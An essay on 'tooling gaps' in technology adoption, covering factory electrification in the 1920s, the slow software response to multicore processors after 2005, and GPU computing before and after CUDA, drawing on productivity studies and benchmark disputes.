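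Other economic historians doubt that the pattern was general. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, argued that American productivity accelerated first because electric production methods spread much faster in the United States. But Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost from electric power. The gains differed widely between countries and industries. This variation is hard to explain if electricity alone was enough to raise productivity, but it is compatible with David and Wright's view that the American surge also depended on wages and hiring.

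### Electricity's share of the 1920s surge

The American surge was unusually widespread, with productivity growth speeding up in 13 of 14 major branches of manufacturing. David and Wright infer that these increases had a common cause. Using a comparison from the economist Arnold Harberger, they write that growth in the 1920s looked to them like yeast, which makes a whole loaf rise, rather than mushrooms, which pop up here and there for unrelated reasons. They found that output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more.

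In *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2015), Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer argue that productivity rose in nearly every industry at once, but for reasons that differed between industries. They estimate that electrical capital contributed 28% of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity in the 1920s. This figure includes spillovers, which are benefits to firms that did not pay for them, such as lessons from another firm's new layout. The electrical contribution also varied more between industries than the rest of productivity growth did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if electrification had raised productivity evenly. Damron puts the available estimates of electricity's contribution between a quarter and a half, with David's apparently the highest.

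Spillovers are the weakest part of these calculations. In a heavily revised version of their paper, *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2017), Bakker and colleagues tested whether productivity accelerated more in industries that added more electric motor power per hour of labour. They concluded that spillovers from electricity did not drive productivity growth, but cautioned that economists have no agreed way to measure spillovers. This comparison also can't detect a gain that every industry shared equally. The journal version, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019), again found that growth was broadly based across industries.

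In defence of David, one could argue that growth accounting understates electricity's contribution. It counts a conveyor or a single-storey building as non-electrical capital, even if the owner would not have bought it without electric motors. This is a fair point, but it does not apply to all such capital. Much of the new equipment for moving materials did not require electric power, and Ford's assembly line at Highland Park was fully developed by the eve of the First World War with a mixture of group and unit drive.

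Alexander Field's work bears less directly on the dispute. According to Bakker and colleagues, Field found that productivity growth in the 1920s was concentrated in manufacturing, which fits an explanation based on factories. But Field also called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the century, and by then factories had largely finished switching to electric drive. Bakker and colleagues reject that ranking and put growth across the private economy at about 1.9% a year from 1929 to 1941, slightly below the rate from 1948 to 1960. Either way, growth stayed fast after the main switch, so it must have had other sources too.

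Rough arithmetic suggests that electrification accounted for closer to a quarter than half of the rise in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. In the older statistics that David and Wright use, total factor productivity in manufacturing rose by 76% between 1919 and 1929. If every factory in the country had electrified during that decade and gained Damron's 9%, electrification would account for about 15% of the rise, allowing for compounding. A gain of 30%, the top of Crocker's range, would account for a little under half. But more than half of drive capacity was already electric in 1919, so many factories could gain only by moving from shared motors to separate ones.

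### Missing tools or old factories

The tooling gap lasted for more of the forty years in some kinds of factory than in others. Until about 1904 nearly all factories lacked suitable equipment. The alternating-current induction motor went on sale in 1892. It was cheaper and simpler than direct-current motors and did not spark, but operators could not vary its speed without impairing its performance. In 1901 machine makers still generally did not build their tools so that a motor could be attached directly. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their range for unit drive (one motor per machine), and more specialised machines were reducing the need for variable speed.

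From then on, a large firm that could afford to generate its own electricity could buy most of what it needed. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity made on site. Many small firms had to wait for the utilities. Alternating current let utilities send power over long distances, and steam turbines, which became the dominant engine around 1917, made power cheaper. By 1919, purchased electricity drove 57% of factory motor capacity. Some utilities also supplied expertise, since having motors did not by itself make a factory more productive. In 1905, Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and install them free of charge.

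Counting from 1883, the tooling gap was therefore about 20 years for a large factory and a little over 30 for a small one. Replacing old plant and reorganising production took most of the remaining 20 years for large factories and 10 for small ones. Missing tools thus explain roughly, somewhat more than half of the delay, and old plant explains less of it than David and Wright suggest. This estimate counts the power network as tooling. If expensive electricity is treated only as a high price, the tooling gap ends around 1904 for all factories, and the forty years split about evenly between the tooling gap and what followed. Replacement and reorganisation are harder to separate from each other, because firms often did both at once by building a new factory.

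The most capable users adopted electric drive long before most factories did. General Electric, which made its own motors, was running group drive across a works of nearly 12 acres by 1892. The Government Printing Office had used unit drive to add presses by 1901, about two decades before unit drive became common.

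## Multicore processors and the software that did not use them

Factory owners had to buy motors, and often new buildings, before electricity raised their output. For about thirty years, computer users only had to buy a new processor to make their old programs run faster. That largely ended around 2005, when chip makers stopped raising clock speeds and began putting several cores on each chip, of which most existing programs could use only one.

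### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Intel's chips reached a clock speed of 2 gigahertz (2 billion cycles a second) in August 2001. Herb Sutter, a software architect at Microsoft, pointed out in *A Fundamental Turn Toward Concurrency in Software* (2005) that the earlier trend would have brought 10-gigahertz chips by early 2005. Instead, Intel was selling chips of about 3.4 gigahertz and had just abandoned its plans for a 4-gigahertz one. Sutter attributed the halt to heat, power consumption and leakage, which is current that escapes through transistors even when they are off. The semiconductor industry's 2005 roadmap still projected clock speeds above 10 gigahertz for 2008.

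Flautner (2001), in *Automatic Monitoring for Interactive Performance and Power Reduction*, gives a simplified formula for a chip's power consumption:

P = C × V² × f

Here f is the clock frequency, V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, a measure of how much charge the circuits move. A faster clock also needs a higher voltage, so power rises much more steeply than speed. One low-power Intel chip needed 1.5 volts to run at 773 megahertz but only 0.75 volts at 150 megahertz, where it used less than a twentieth of the power. Five of these chips at the slower setting would together run nearly as many cycles a second as one at the faster setting, using about a quarter of the power.

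That made extra cores attractive to chip makers, who could still fit more transistors on each new chip. But five slow cores match one fast core only if somebody has divided the program into five parts that can run at the same time.

### Two sets of predictions

Sutter told programmers that their "free lunch" was over. Larger on-chip memories would still speed up old programs a little, but most programs would gain almost nothing from extra cores unless programmers redesigned them. He expected concurrency, or writing programs that do several things at once, to change programming as much as object-oriented programming had in the 1990s. He argued that such revolutions rest on technologies that have already matured for years, because a new software technology generally takes at least seven years to become solid enough for broad use. Concurrent programming was about as old as object-oriented programming,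 which dates from the late 1960s. He urged programmers to start learning concurrent programming at once.

*The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research*, a 2006 report by researchers at Berkeley, predicted that the industry's plan to double the number of cores with each generation of chips might work for 2 to 8 processors but would bring diminishing returns at 16 and 32. It recommended designing for thousands of simple cores per chip, with programming methods built around programmers' needs. It also recommended a larger role for autotuners, programs that try many versions of a piece of code and keep the fastest.

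According to HPCwire's *Our Manycore Future* (2007), the report argued that successful designs of this kind could reset hardware and software plans for 30 years. David Patterson, a co-author, told HPCwire that if programmers could not easily use the extra cores, customers would get less and less from buying new computers. By 2010 Patterson was comparing the switch to a "Hail Mary pass", a long, desperate throw in American football. insideHPC's *Patterson* (2010) quotes a passage saying that the industry had made the switch "without any clear notion of how such devices would in general be programmed".

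### Why parallel programs are hard to write

Suppose a program searches a large photograph for a face and gives each of four cores a quarter of the picture. The face may lie across two quarters, so the cores have to exchange information. If one quarter contains far more detail than the others, three cores finish early and wait for the fourth. Moving data also takes a lot of energy. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) estimates that fetching the numbers for one arithmetic operation from across a chip takes about ten times as much energy as the operation itself. Programmers therefore want to keep data close together, but they have to spread it out to keep every core busy.

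Shared data causes a different problem. A *thread* is a sequence of instructions that can run alongside others in the same program. Suppose two threads each add one to a counter that stands at 5. If the second reads the counter before the first has written its result, both write 6 and one addition is lost. Programmers call this a race. Whether it happens depends on timing that may differ by billionths of a second, so the program can pass a thousand tests and then fail.

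The usual fix is a lock, which lets only one thread use the counter at a time. But threads that queue for the same lock may run no faster than a single thread would, and two threads that each hold a lock the other needs will wait forever. Sutter had met many teams whose programs passed heavy testing and ran perfectly for customers until one customer installed a machine with several processors. The threads had taken turns on a single processor, and errors the teams had never seen appeared once the threads ran at the same time.

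Sutter expected little help from compilers that try to divide ordinary programs among cores automatically. Such a program lists its steps in a fixed order, and a compiler has to prove that two steps don't affect each other before it can schedule them to run at the same time. Often the programmer needs a different algorithm, which the compiler cannot produce.

Before 2005, programmers also had little reason to build better tools. Single processors were doubling in speed about every 18 months. Flautner calculated that a program that kept 1.5 processors busy on a two-processor machine ran only as fast as the same program would on a single processor about nine months later. A programmer who waited got most of the benefit without extra work. Several companies that tried to build a business on parallel computers failed.

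### Amdahl's law

Even perfect tools cannot speed up the part of a task that has to run in sequence. *Amdahl's law*, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest possible gain:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

where p is the share of the original running time that can be divided among cores and n is the number of cores. If a program takes 100 seconds and 90% of the work is parallel, eight cores reduce those 90 seconds to 11.25. The other 10 seconds remain, so the program takes 21.25 seconds and runs about 4.7 times faster. With unlimited cores it would still take 10 seconds, so it could never run more than 10 times faster.

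| Parallel share | 2 cores | 8 cores | 64 cores | Unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 4.7 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 7.5 | 39 | 100 |

These figures ignore the time cores spend communicating, so real gains are usually smaller. They also apply to a task of fixed size. A weather forecaster with more cores may choose a finer grid instead of a faster answer, and the share of the work that can run in parallel then tends to grow with the task.

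The law also implies that mixing different kinds of core can improve performance. With 100 small cores, the program that is 90% parallel runs 9.2 times faster than on one of them. Replacing ten of the small cores with one large core that runs the sequential part twice as fast raises the speedup to 16.7.

### How many cores desktop programs used

*Thread-level parallelism* is the average number of threads running at once, counted only while at least one is running. The formula is

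TLP = (c₁ + 2c₂ + 3c₃ + …) / (1 − c₀)

where c₀ is the share of time when the machine is idle, c₁ the share when exactly one thread is running, and so on. Suppose a four-core machine is idle 60% of the time, runs one thread for 30%, two threads for 5% and four threads for 5%. The top line is 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.60, and dividing by 0.40 gives a thread-level parallelism of 1.5. Ordinary utilisation would be only 15%, mostly because the user was reading or thinking.

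Flautner devised this measure for a survey of 52 desktop workloads, run mainly on a machine with four processors. Most scored below 1.5. The exceptions had obvious parallel work, such as a video player that programmers had divided by hand (3.76) and a tool that compiled many files at once (3.27). A second processor still helped, partly because the operating system could run at the same time as the program. *Thread Level Parallelism and Interactive Performance of Desktop Applications* (Flautner, Uhlig and colleagues, 2000) reports that adding one cut the response time to mouse clicks by an average of 22%, where the maximum possible was 50%. Flautner concluded that two processors were useful in a desktop computer but four were rarely worth buying.

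Ten years later, when multicore chips were standard, Blake, Dreslinski and colleagues repeated the experiment on a computer with eight cores that could run 16 threads at once (*Evolution of Thread-Level Parallelism in Desktop Applications*, 2010). People followed a fixed script by hand at least five times for each program. Office programs averaged 1.2 threads at once, games 1.6, web browsers 2.0 and image editors 2.1. Only video editing and conversion made heavy use of the machine, averaging 7.4. Blake and colleagues concluded that two or three cores were more than adequate for most programs.

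Programmers had created plenty of threads by then. In one test Adobe Reader created 239, but on average fewer than 1.5 were running at once. Flautner had seen the same thing in 2000, when programmers mostly used threads to keep jobs apart in the code rather than to make programs run faster.

The third study, *Parallelism Analysis of Prominent Desktop Applications* (Feng, Pal and colleagues, 2019), measured a higher average, 3.1 in 2018, and most programs briefly reached the maximum of 12. Feng and colleagues concluded that software had become better at using the hardware but could still improve. Some of the rise may come from the choice of programs, since the study included newer kinds of work such as cryptocurrency mining.

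An average can also understate how many cores are worth having. A program that runs one thread for nine seconds and eight threads for one second has an average thread-level parallelism of 1.7, which suggests that two cores would be enough. But on two cores the eight-thread part would take four seconds, so the whole job would take 13 seconds instead of 10. Blake and colleagues saw this pattern in Photoshop, where extra cores shortened the bursts of work when the user applied a filter. So "two or three cores are enough" describes average use fairly but is slightly too strong as advice to buyers.

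The measure also counts any running thread, including the virus scanner that accounted for much of the improvement in office programs on Windows. Faster individual cores can lower the score, which is how Blake and colleagues explain why Photoshop scored lower in 2010 than in 2000.

### Ordinary code and expert code

Researchers at Intel directly measured how much speed programs lose, which thread counts don't show. They took 11 demanding calculations, including option pricing, sorting and the reconstruction of medical scans, and compared simple C or C++ code for each with the fastest version an expert could write. They called the difference the "Ninja gap", after the few programmers able to close it.

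On a six-core chip, the expert code ran 24 times faster than the simple code on average, and up to 53 times faster. On an older two-core chip, it ran about 7 times faster on average. The gap grew because each new chip had more cores, which the simple code left unused. Schardl found a similar effect when running the matrix programs on a newer server.

The researchers then tried to close the gap without writing expert code. They added short annotations telling the compiler which loops it could safely divide among cores or turn into vector instructions. With a recent compiler, this reduced the average gap to about 3. They also made well-known changes to the algorithms, such as storing similar values side by side and using tiling, as in the matrix programs. These brought the gap down to about 1.3. The same changes left a gap of only 1.2 on Intel's Xeon Phi, a co-processor with about 60 cores,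 so programmers would not have to start again with each new generation of processors.

This is good evidence that most of the gap came from missing tools and knowledge, at least for these calculations, but it is weaker evidence about software in general. The researchers chose tasks with a lot of parallel work, and their employer sells both the chips and the compiler. They were also the ones who judged that the changes took little effort. Nobody timed ordinary programmers, who might need days to discover that a program is slow because of how it stores its data, even if the repair takes an hour.

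### Missing tools or no need

Some desktop programs might have left cores idle because programmers lacked the tools to use them, and others because the work never needed them.

Much office work did not need more cores. On the fast machine in 2010, Microsoft Word left every core idle about 70% of the time. Blake and colleagues judged that a single core was already fast enough for this sort of work. Extra speed also does not improve video playback once every frame appears on time.

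But this explanation fails when programs that do the same job differ in how much they do in parallel. On the same computer, the game *Call of Duty 4* averaged 2.1 threads on Windows and 1.2 in its Macintosh version. The programmers who ported it had not carried over the parallel work. In 2000, web browsers on Windows NT averaged about 1.2 threads, while a browser on BeOS, an operating system designed for several processors, averaged 1.35 to 1.43 because it drew each object on a page in parallel. The task therefore allowed some parallel work that the other browsers did not do.

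Blake and colleagues also repeated their tests on a computer with a much slower chip, whose cores each ran at about 30% of the speed of those in the larger machine. The programs' scores barely changed, whereas they should have risen a lot if programs had used few cores only because one was fast enough. Office programs averaged 1.4, although the chip could run four threads at once. The tester complained of long waits in almost every program, so users would have welcomed more speed, but the software could not use the idle cores to provide it.

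Blake and colleagues took this as evidence that software was the main limit, while conceding that the low parallelism of games and browsers "may be inherent". The results from the slow chip don't settle whether it is, because a program would have scored badly whether it could not be divided among cores or nobody had yet divided it. For web applications, the missing tool is easier to identify. Radoi, Herhut and colleagues point out in *Are Web Applications Ready for Parallelism?* that JavaScript, the only language that all major browsers supported, was sequential by design. It therefore gave web developers no ordinary way to use several cores.

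Most of the idle cores in office work and video playback were probably not needed, while a good part of those in games and browsers were probably idle because the software had not been written to use them. The higher average in 2018 fits this view, but it is weak evidence because the programs changed.

### Servers, scientific computing and games

Servers made use of multiple processors before desktop computers did, because a server handles requests from many people and most of those requests are unrelated. Sutter had designed a database server that gave each session its own thread, and it ran well on several processors because the sessions rarely touched the same data. Programmers could write the code for each request much as before and let the server run many copies. A company can also rent out cores that one customer doesn't need. Sutter's *Welcome to the Jungle* gives the example of a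 30,000-core system rented in the summer of 2011 for under $1,300 an hour.

Scientists had different advantages. Many of their calculations apply the same operation to millions of points, and they could usually find a use for a larger calculation. They had also been writing parallel programs for decades, so they already had methods suited to multicore chips. The code was often laborious to write, but a laboratory that needed a result would pay for the work.

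Most games used a single thread until about 2005, when multicore chips arrived in both PCs and game consoles. A console's hardware stays the same for years across millions of machines, so developers could not wait for faster hardware. This gave them a strong reason to use more cores sooner than office software did, but the most parallel game in the 2010 tests kept only about two threads running, which left some cores unused.

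### What became of the predictions

Sutter was right about the hardware. Single cores continued to improve after 2005, but more slowly, and by 2011 multicore chips were in every mainstream type of computer, including phones and tablets. In *Welcome to the Jungle*, about six years after the warning, Sutter judged that programmers were "mostly there" with the software too. They had libraries for dividing work among cores, debuggers and profilers for parallel programs, and operating systems that could run them.

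In the same year, a National Research Council committee was much less satisfied, finding that "no compelling programming paradigms for general parallel systems have yet emerged". Both judgments can be true, because a library can help programmers who already know which work to divide without making parallel programming easy for everyone else. The thread counts from 2010 and 2018 fit the committee's view better.

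No new parallel language took over mainstream programming, though some researchers had thought one was necessary. Programmers mostly added libraries and annotations to the languages they already used, and the Intel results suggest that this was enough for regular, demanding calculations. Some of these additions did not last. Intel later dropped Cilk Plus, an extension to C and C++ that its researchers had partly relied on, but OpenMP, an older set of annotations that they also used, survived. Autotuners did not displace compilers either. In the one comparison the Intel researchers made, their compiled code ran about 1.3 times faster than autotuned code.

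General-purpose processors in ordinary computers did not reach the thousands of cores that the Berkeley group aimed for, although graphics chips came to have very large numbers of much simpler cores. In a survey by the game store Steam from about 2024, 32% of players' computers had six cores, 21% had eight and 18% had four. Hardly any had more than 24. People who play games tend to buy fairly powerful machines, so most office computers are unlikely to have had more. The group's warning about diminishing returns at 16 and 32 processors has held up much better than its target. The survey can't show whether makers kept core counts this low because programming stayed hard or because customers had little use for more cores.

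The length of the tooling gap therefore depends on the kind of program. Servers and scientific computing had usable methods before multicore chips arrived, so their gap was close to zero. For regular calculations on ordinary computers, the gap lasted about six or seven years, from 2005 until libraries and compilers addressed it around 2011. For desktop software in general, the gap had narrowed but not closed by 2018, thirteen years after the switch to multicore. Many users never had to wait for tools, because a few specialists could write a parallel program and give it to everyone. Handbrake, a free video converter, already kept eight or nine threads busy in 2010, and its users only had to click a button.

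## General computing on graphics chips before and after CUDA

Around 2009, a typical new desktop computer had two or four cores in its main processor and more than a hundred simpler ones on its graphics card. A graphics chip, or *GPU*, works out the colours of the pixels in a game and can handle many pixels at once because the colour of one rarely depends on another. Scientists wanted to use this computing power for their own calculations, but at first they had to write each calculation as if they were telling the chip to draw a picture.

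Early graphics chips could only do what their designers had built in. Around 2000, chip makers began to let game programmers supply *shaders*, small programs that the chip runs for every pixel or for every corner of a shape. *Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) cites work from 2001 on a programmable unit for processing corners, from 2002 on general-purpose computing on graphics chips, and from 2003 on cloud simulations and solvers for systems of equations. Brook, a programming language that hid the graphics operations from programmers, came out in 2004. Nvidia, a maker of graphics chips, announced its CUDA programming system in November 2006 and released it in 2007. AlexNet, the neural network that made graphics chips standard equipment in AI research, won an image-recognition contest in 2012.

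### Adding two lists by drawing a rectangle

On an ordinary processor, a programmer can add two lists of numbers with a two-line loop. Göddeke, in *GPGPU::Basic Math Tutorial*, explains how to do almost the same sum on a graphics chip of about 2005:

1. The program opens a window, only to gain access to the graphics chip. It then redirects the chip's output from the screen to a hidden image, because the screen stores just 256 levels of each colour, far too few for scientific work.
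2. It copies each list into an image. A pixel has four channels (red, green, blue and opacity), so it can hold four numbers, and a list of 1,048,576 numbers fills an image of 512 by 512 pixels. A third, blank image will hold the answer, since the chip cannot read and write the same image at once.
3. The programmer supplies a shader that looks up the colours at one position in both images, adds them and returns the sum as a colour. If the two pixels hold (3, 1, 4, 1) and (2, 7, 1, 8), the new pixel is (5, 8, 5, 9).
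4. The program lines up the view so that each pixel it draws matches exactly one pixel in the images, and draws a rectangle over the whole picture. To colour the rectangle, the chip has to run the shader 262,144 times, with many runs going on at once.
5. The program copies the finished picture back to main memory and reads the colours as numbers.

Copying data to and from the chip was slow compared with the arithmetic, so programmers tried to keep everything on the chip and use each image as the input for the next. The code also depended on the make of chip. Göddeke could not write a program that ran unchanged on both an older Nvidia chip and one from ATI. For some problems, deciding how to lay out the data as images took most of the programmer's time.

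### What the chips could not do

A shader could read from anywhere in an image but could write only to its own pixel. Harris (2005), in the programming handbook *GPU Gems 2*, explains that the chip fixed the position of each result before the shader started. For example, to count how many pixels in a photograph have each level of brightness, an ordinary program looks at each pixel and adds one to the matching counter. A shader could not choose which counter to update, so the programmer had to run it once for each counter, searching the photograph for matching pixels each time.

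Shaders working on different pixels could not exchange results. To add up all the numbers in a 512 by 512 image, the programmer had to draw a new image half as wide and half as high, in which each pixel was the sum of four pixels from the previous image. It took nine of these passes to get down to one pixel.

The chips also had no whole-number arithmetic. Programmers instead used decimal-style "floating-point" numbers, which are exact for whole numbers only up to a limit. The limit was 131,072 on ATI's chips and 16,777,216 on Nvidia's, where a counter that reached it would stay there however many times the program added one. In a talk, Mackenzie (2005) listed "many and serious restrictions", including a loss of speed whenever neighbouring pixels needed different instructions.

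Most of these limits were in the circuits, so better software could not remove them. If a scientist in 2004 could not run a program on a graphics chip, the cause might have been a missing tool or a limit of the chip itself.

### What Brook hid and what CUDA added

Brook supplied the missing tools by letting programmers write in C, with a few additions for describing lists of data and the operation to perform on each item. Its compiler turned the operation into a shader, and its supporting software managed the images and the drawing. Buck and colleagues tested Brook on five applications, including ray tracing and image segmentation, and found that the programs ran about as fast as hand-written graphics code.

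According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's CUDA*, the graphics software underneath Brook could add a lot of extra work. Chip makers also kept changing their drivers to make games faster, and any update could stop Brook programs from working. So few companies would build a product on Brook, and it remained mostly a tool for researchers.

Ian Buck, who led the work on Brook, joined Nvidia in 2004 and helped to develop CUDA. In an interview with The Next Platform, Buck recalled asking people in many industries what they needed and finding that "no one wanted to learn a new language", even if keeping the old one meant somewhat slower programs. CUDA therefore changed C as little as possible, adding a way to mark a function that should run on the graphics chip and a way to call it. Programmers no longer needed to know about pixels. Nvidia also started a team to write libraries, so many users could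 call ready-made functions without programming the chip themselves.

Nvidia announced CUDA on 8 November 2006, and only one of its graphics boards, the GeForce 8800, could run it at the time (Newton, 2007, *2007: ATI, NVIDIA Reach for High Performance Computing Status*). Older chips lacked the necessary circuits. A CUDA program runs as thousands of threads, which the programmer arranges in blocks. Each thread can write to any place in the chip's main memory. Threads in the same block also share a small, very fast memory and can wait for one another, so they can add up a list together without drawing a series of ever smaller pictures.

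The length of the tooling gap depends on the capability. For simple arithmetic on long lists, it lasted about six years, from 2001 to 2007, with Brook as a partial solution halfway through. For programs that needed scattered writes or cooperation between threads, it lasted less than a year, because the necessary circuits and the compiler arrived almost together. Counting six years for every use would wrongly attribute the early chips' hardware limits to missing software.

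### Measured gains and what they were measured against

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and most of the computation is matrix multiplication. Graphics chips were well suited to this, and researchers were running neural networks on them three years before CUDA's release.

| Year | Task | Times faster | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Running a small network that finds text in pictures | about 20 | processor code of unknown quality |
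| 2004 | Brook test programs | up to 7 | processor versions of the same programs |
| 2005 | Training a network to read handwritten digits | up to 3.3 | plain processor code |
| 2006 | Convolutional networks that read characters | 3.1–4.1 | unimproved processor code |
| 2009 | Training deep belief networks with CUDA | 12–72 | two processor cores using a tuned library |

The first row comes from *GPU implementation of neural networks* (Oh and Jung, 2004). They ran an already trained network, which is easier than training one, and did not describe the CPU program they compared it with. Creating the images that held the data took nearly nine-tenths of the graphics chip's time.

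Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained a two-layer network using about twenty different shaders. They also tested Intel's mathematical library on the processor, which makes their comparison more informative. For a network with 1,000 units in its middle layer, training on the graphics chip was 3.3 times as fast as plain code on the processor, but the library was 2.2 times as fast as plain code, so the graphics chip was only about 1.5 times as fast as the library. With 200 units, the library was faster than the graphics chip. Steinkraus and colleagues could not tune their shaders properly because neither Nvidia nor ATI had published how the chips' fast memory worked.

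*High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) reports a similar result for *convolutional* networks, which apply the same small set of parameters at every position in an image. Rearranging this work as matrix multiplication and using a good library made the networks run 2.4 to 3.0 times faster on the processor. Moving to a graphics chip raised the gain only to between 3.1 and 4.1 times. Before CUDA, then, a researcher could get most of the available speed by improving the processor code, without using a graphics chip.

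Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, reported much larger gains. They trained deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data. The largest fully connected network they timed, in which every input connected to every unit, had 45 million parameters. The graphics chip processed a million training examples in 29 minutes, while the two-core processor took more than a day. These times include moving data, which they kept to a minimum by storing the parameters permanently on the graphics card. This mattered because moving data could take far longer than the computation. It took 99.5% of the time when they multiplied a single pair of 1,000 by 1,000 matrices. The advantage was smaller, about tenfold, for a network whose units each received input from one patch of the image, because the chip then had to multiply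 many small matrices instead of a few big ones.

### The dispute over hundredfold speedups

By 2010 Nvidia was citing developers whose programs ran a hundred times faster on its chips. Lee, Kim and colleagues at Intel tested such claims in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010). They compared Nvidia's GTX 280 with a four-core Intel processor on 14 calculations with plenty of parallel work, using good code that they had tuned or obtained for each chip. The graphics chip was 2.5 times faster on average.

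| Calculation | Earlier claim | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating fluid flow | 114 | 5.0 |
| Pricing stock options | 50 | 1.8 |
| Multiplying sparse matrices by vectors | 50 | 1.9 |
| Fourier transform | 40 | 3.0 |

The specifications of the two chips support the lower figures. The GTX 280 had three to nine times the processor's peak arithmetic speed, depending on which operations a program could use, and between four and five times its memory speed. A program that ran a hundred times faster on the GTX 280 must have been very slow on the processor, unless it used special circuits that the processor lacked. One of the 14 calculations, collision detection, ran 14.9 times faster because it used the graphics chip's special circuits for looking up images. Two others, sorting and part of a physics simulation for games, ran faster on the processor.

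Intel sold processors and had no competitive graphics chip, so its researchers had an interest in finding that graphics chips had only a small speed advantage. A blogger writing as mrb, in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, objected that they had compared a two-year-old graphics chip with a recent processor. The complaint is fair, but the age difference is too small to justify the hundredfold claims. Owens, Luebke and colleagues (2005), in *A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware*, put the growth in graphics chips' speed at 1.7 to 2.3 times a year. Two more years at the highest rate would raise Intel's average speedup from 2.5 to about 13 times. Lee and colleagues had also left out the time for moving data, an omission that favoured the graphics chip. Nvidia publicised the paper as an admission by its rival, and SlashGear's *Intel Says GPUs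 Are Only 14x Faster Than CPUs* took its headline from the best result.

The largest gain in the neural network experiments also looks too high. Raina and colleagues measured a speedup of up to 72 times with the same model of graphics chip that Intel tested. If each of their two processor cores could do as much arithmetic per cycle as the cores in Intel's test, the graphics chip's peak speed was at most about 18 times the processor's. Their matrix library was well tuned, so the processor was probably losing time in other parts of the program.

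Still, the people who reported hundredfold gains may have described their own experience correctly, because few scientists write expert processor code. The Intel study of multicore chips found that expert code ran 24 times faster than simple code on six cores. Multiplying that by 2.5 gives 60, so a scientist who replaced a simple program with a good CUDA one could plausibly see a gain that large, although the two figures come from different chips and tasks. Most of the gain would come from rewriting the program to run in parallel. CUDA gave people a reason to do that and a fairly direct way to do it, so the tool was useful even when the chip itself contributed little to the gain.

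### How the chips steered research

Steinkraus and colleagues considered several kinds of machine learning, including decision trees and support vector machines, before choosing neural networks because these suited the chip. They rejected all the others because those methods needed too much access to memory.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that this has happened throughout the history of computing. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it fits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example of an idea that lost for a long time is neural networks. A form of backpropagation, the main training method, existed by the 1960s, and researchers had combined it with convolutional networks by 1989. But ordinary processors were slow at multiplying large matrices, and the popular AI languages, LISP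 and Prolog, were designed for logic. Some engineers built special machines for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but without a mass market these were too expensive to keep improving. Graphics chips had such a market because millions of people bought them to play games.

Hooker compares two projects that trained networks to recognise cats. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Without graphics chips, few laboratories other than very rich ones could have tried the idea.

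The available hardware may now favour neural networks at the expense of other ideas. Capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional ones, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips and other AI hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, the design behind today's language models. Chip makers optimise for transformers, which makes it harder to show the potential of rivals such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps.

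This argument is hard to test, as Hooker concedes, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. An idea that performs badly on graphics chips may simply be a bad idea. Which methods suit graphics chips can also change. Searching a tree of data needs the kind of irregular memory access that had ruled out several methods in 2005, yet by 2010 Lee and colleagues found that a graphics chip could search large trees 1.8 times faster than a central processor. The case for a hardware lottery is strongest for neural networks, because they were an old idea that began to succeed soon after the hardware changed.

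### What neural networks were waiting for

CUDA came out five years before AlexNet, so it can't have been the only thing missing. Faster chips, more data and better training methods may also have been needed.

Faster chips account for a good part of the progress between 2005 and 2009. Owens and colleagues found that the performance of ordinary processors grew about 1.4 times a year. At their rates, the speed of graphics chips relative to processors would have risen by a factor of 2 to 7 over the four years between the Nvidia chip that Steinkraus and colleagues used and the GTX 280. The earlier 1.5-fold advantage over a tuned library would have grown to between 3-fold and 11-fold, even if programmers had kept writing shaders. Raina and colleagues measured an advantage of 12-fold to 72-fold. CUDA, its new circuits and its libraries probably explain some of the difference, and slow processor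 code probably explains some of the rest.

Researchers soon used the new tools for convolutional networks too. Raschka's *Machine Learning FAQ* cites a CUDA implementation from 2009 and other graphics-chip implementations from 2010 and 2011. By then computing power was no longer the obvious obstacle. Raina and colleagues could train a network with about 100 million parameters in around a day, whereas AlexNet had about 60 million. The comparison somewhat overstates the earlier achievement, because a convolutional network uses each parameter many times per image and so needs more arithmetic than its size suggests. Even so, large networks were within reach three years before AlexNet.

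Unlike the earlier networks, AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection first presented in 2009. Its designers also used a simpler type of unit that made training faster, and dropout, a technique that switches off units at random during training so that the network is less likely to memorise its examples. They trained it on two Nvidia gaming cards.

The main obstacle to progress in neural networks therefore changed over time. Until about 2006, the chips and their tools were too weak to give researchers much reason to switch. From about 2009, labelled data and training methods lagged behind the chips and tools. CUDA probably led to AlexNet sooner by letting a small university group run large experiments cheaply, but releasing CUDA earlier would have made little further difference to the timing unless somebody had also collected the photographs sooner.

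### Rival chips with weaker software

ATI's chips offer a rough test of how much the software mattered, because Nvidia's lead did not come from having the faster chip. In the 2005 experiments, ATI's chip ran a trained network 3.4 times faster than plain processor code, and Nvidia's ran it 1.4 times faster. In training, the speedups were 7.0 times for ATI's chip and 3.3 times for Nvidia's, but ATI's arithmetic was less precise and the resulting network made about twice as many errors.

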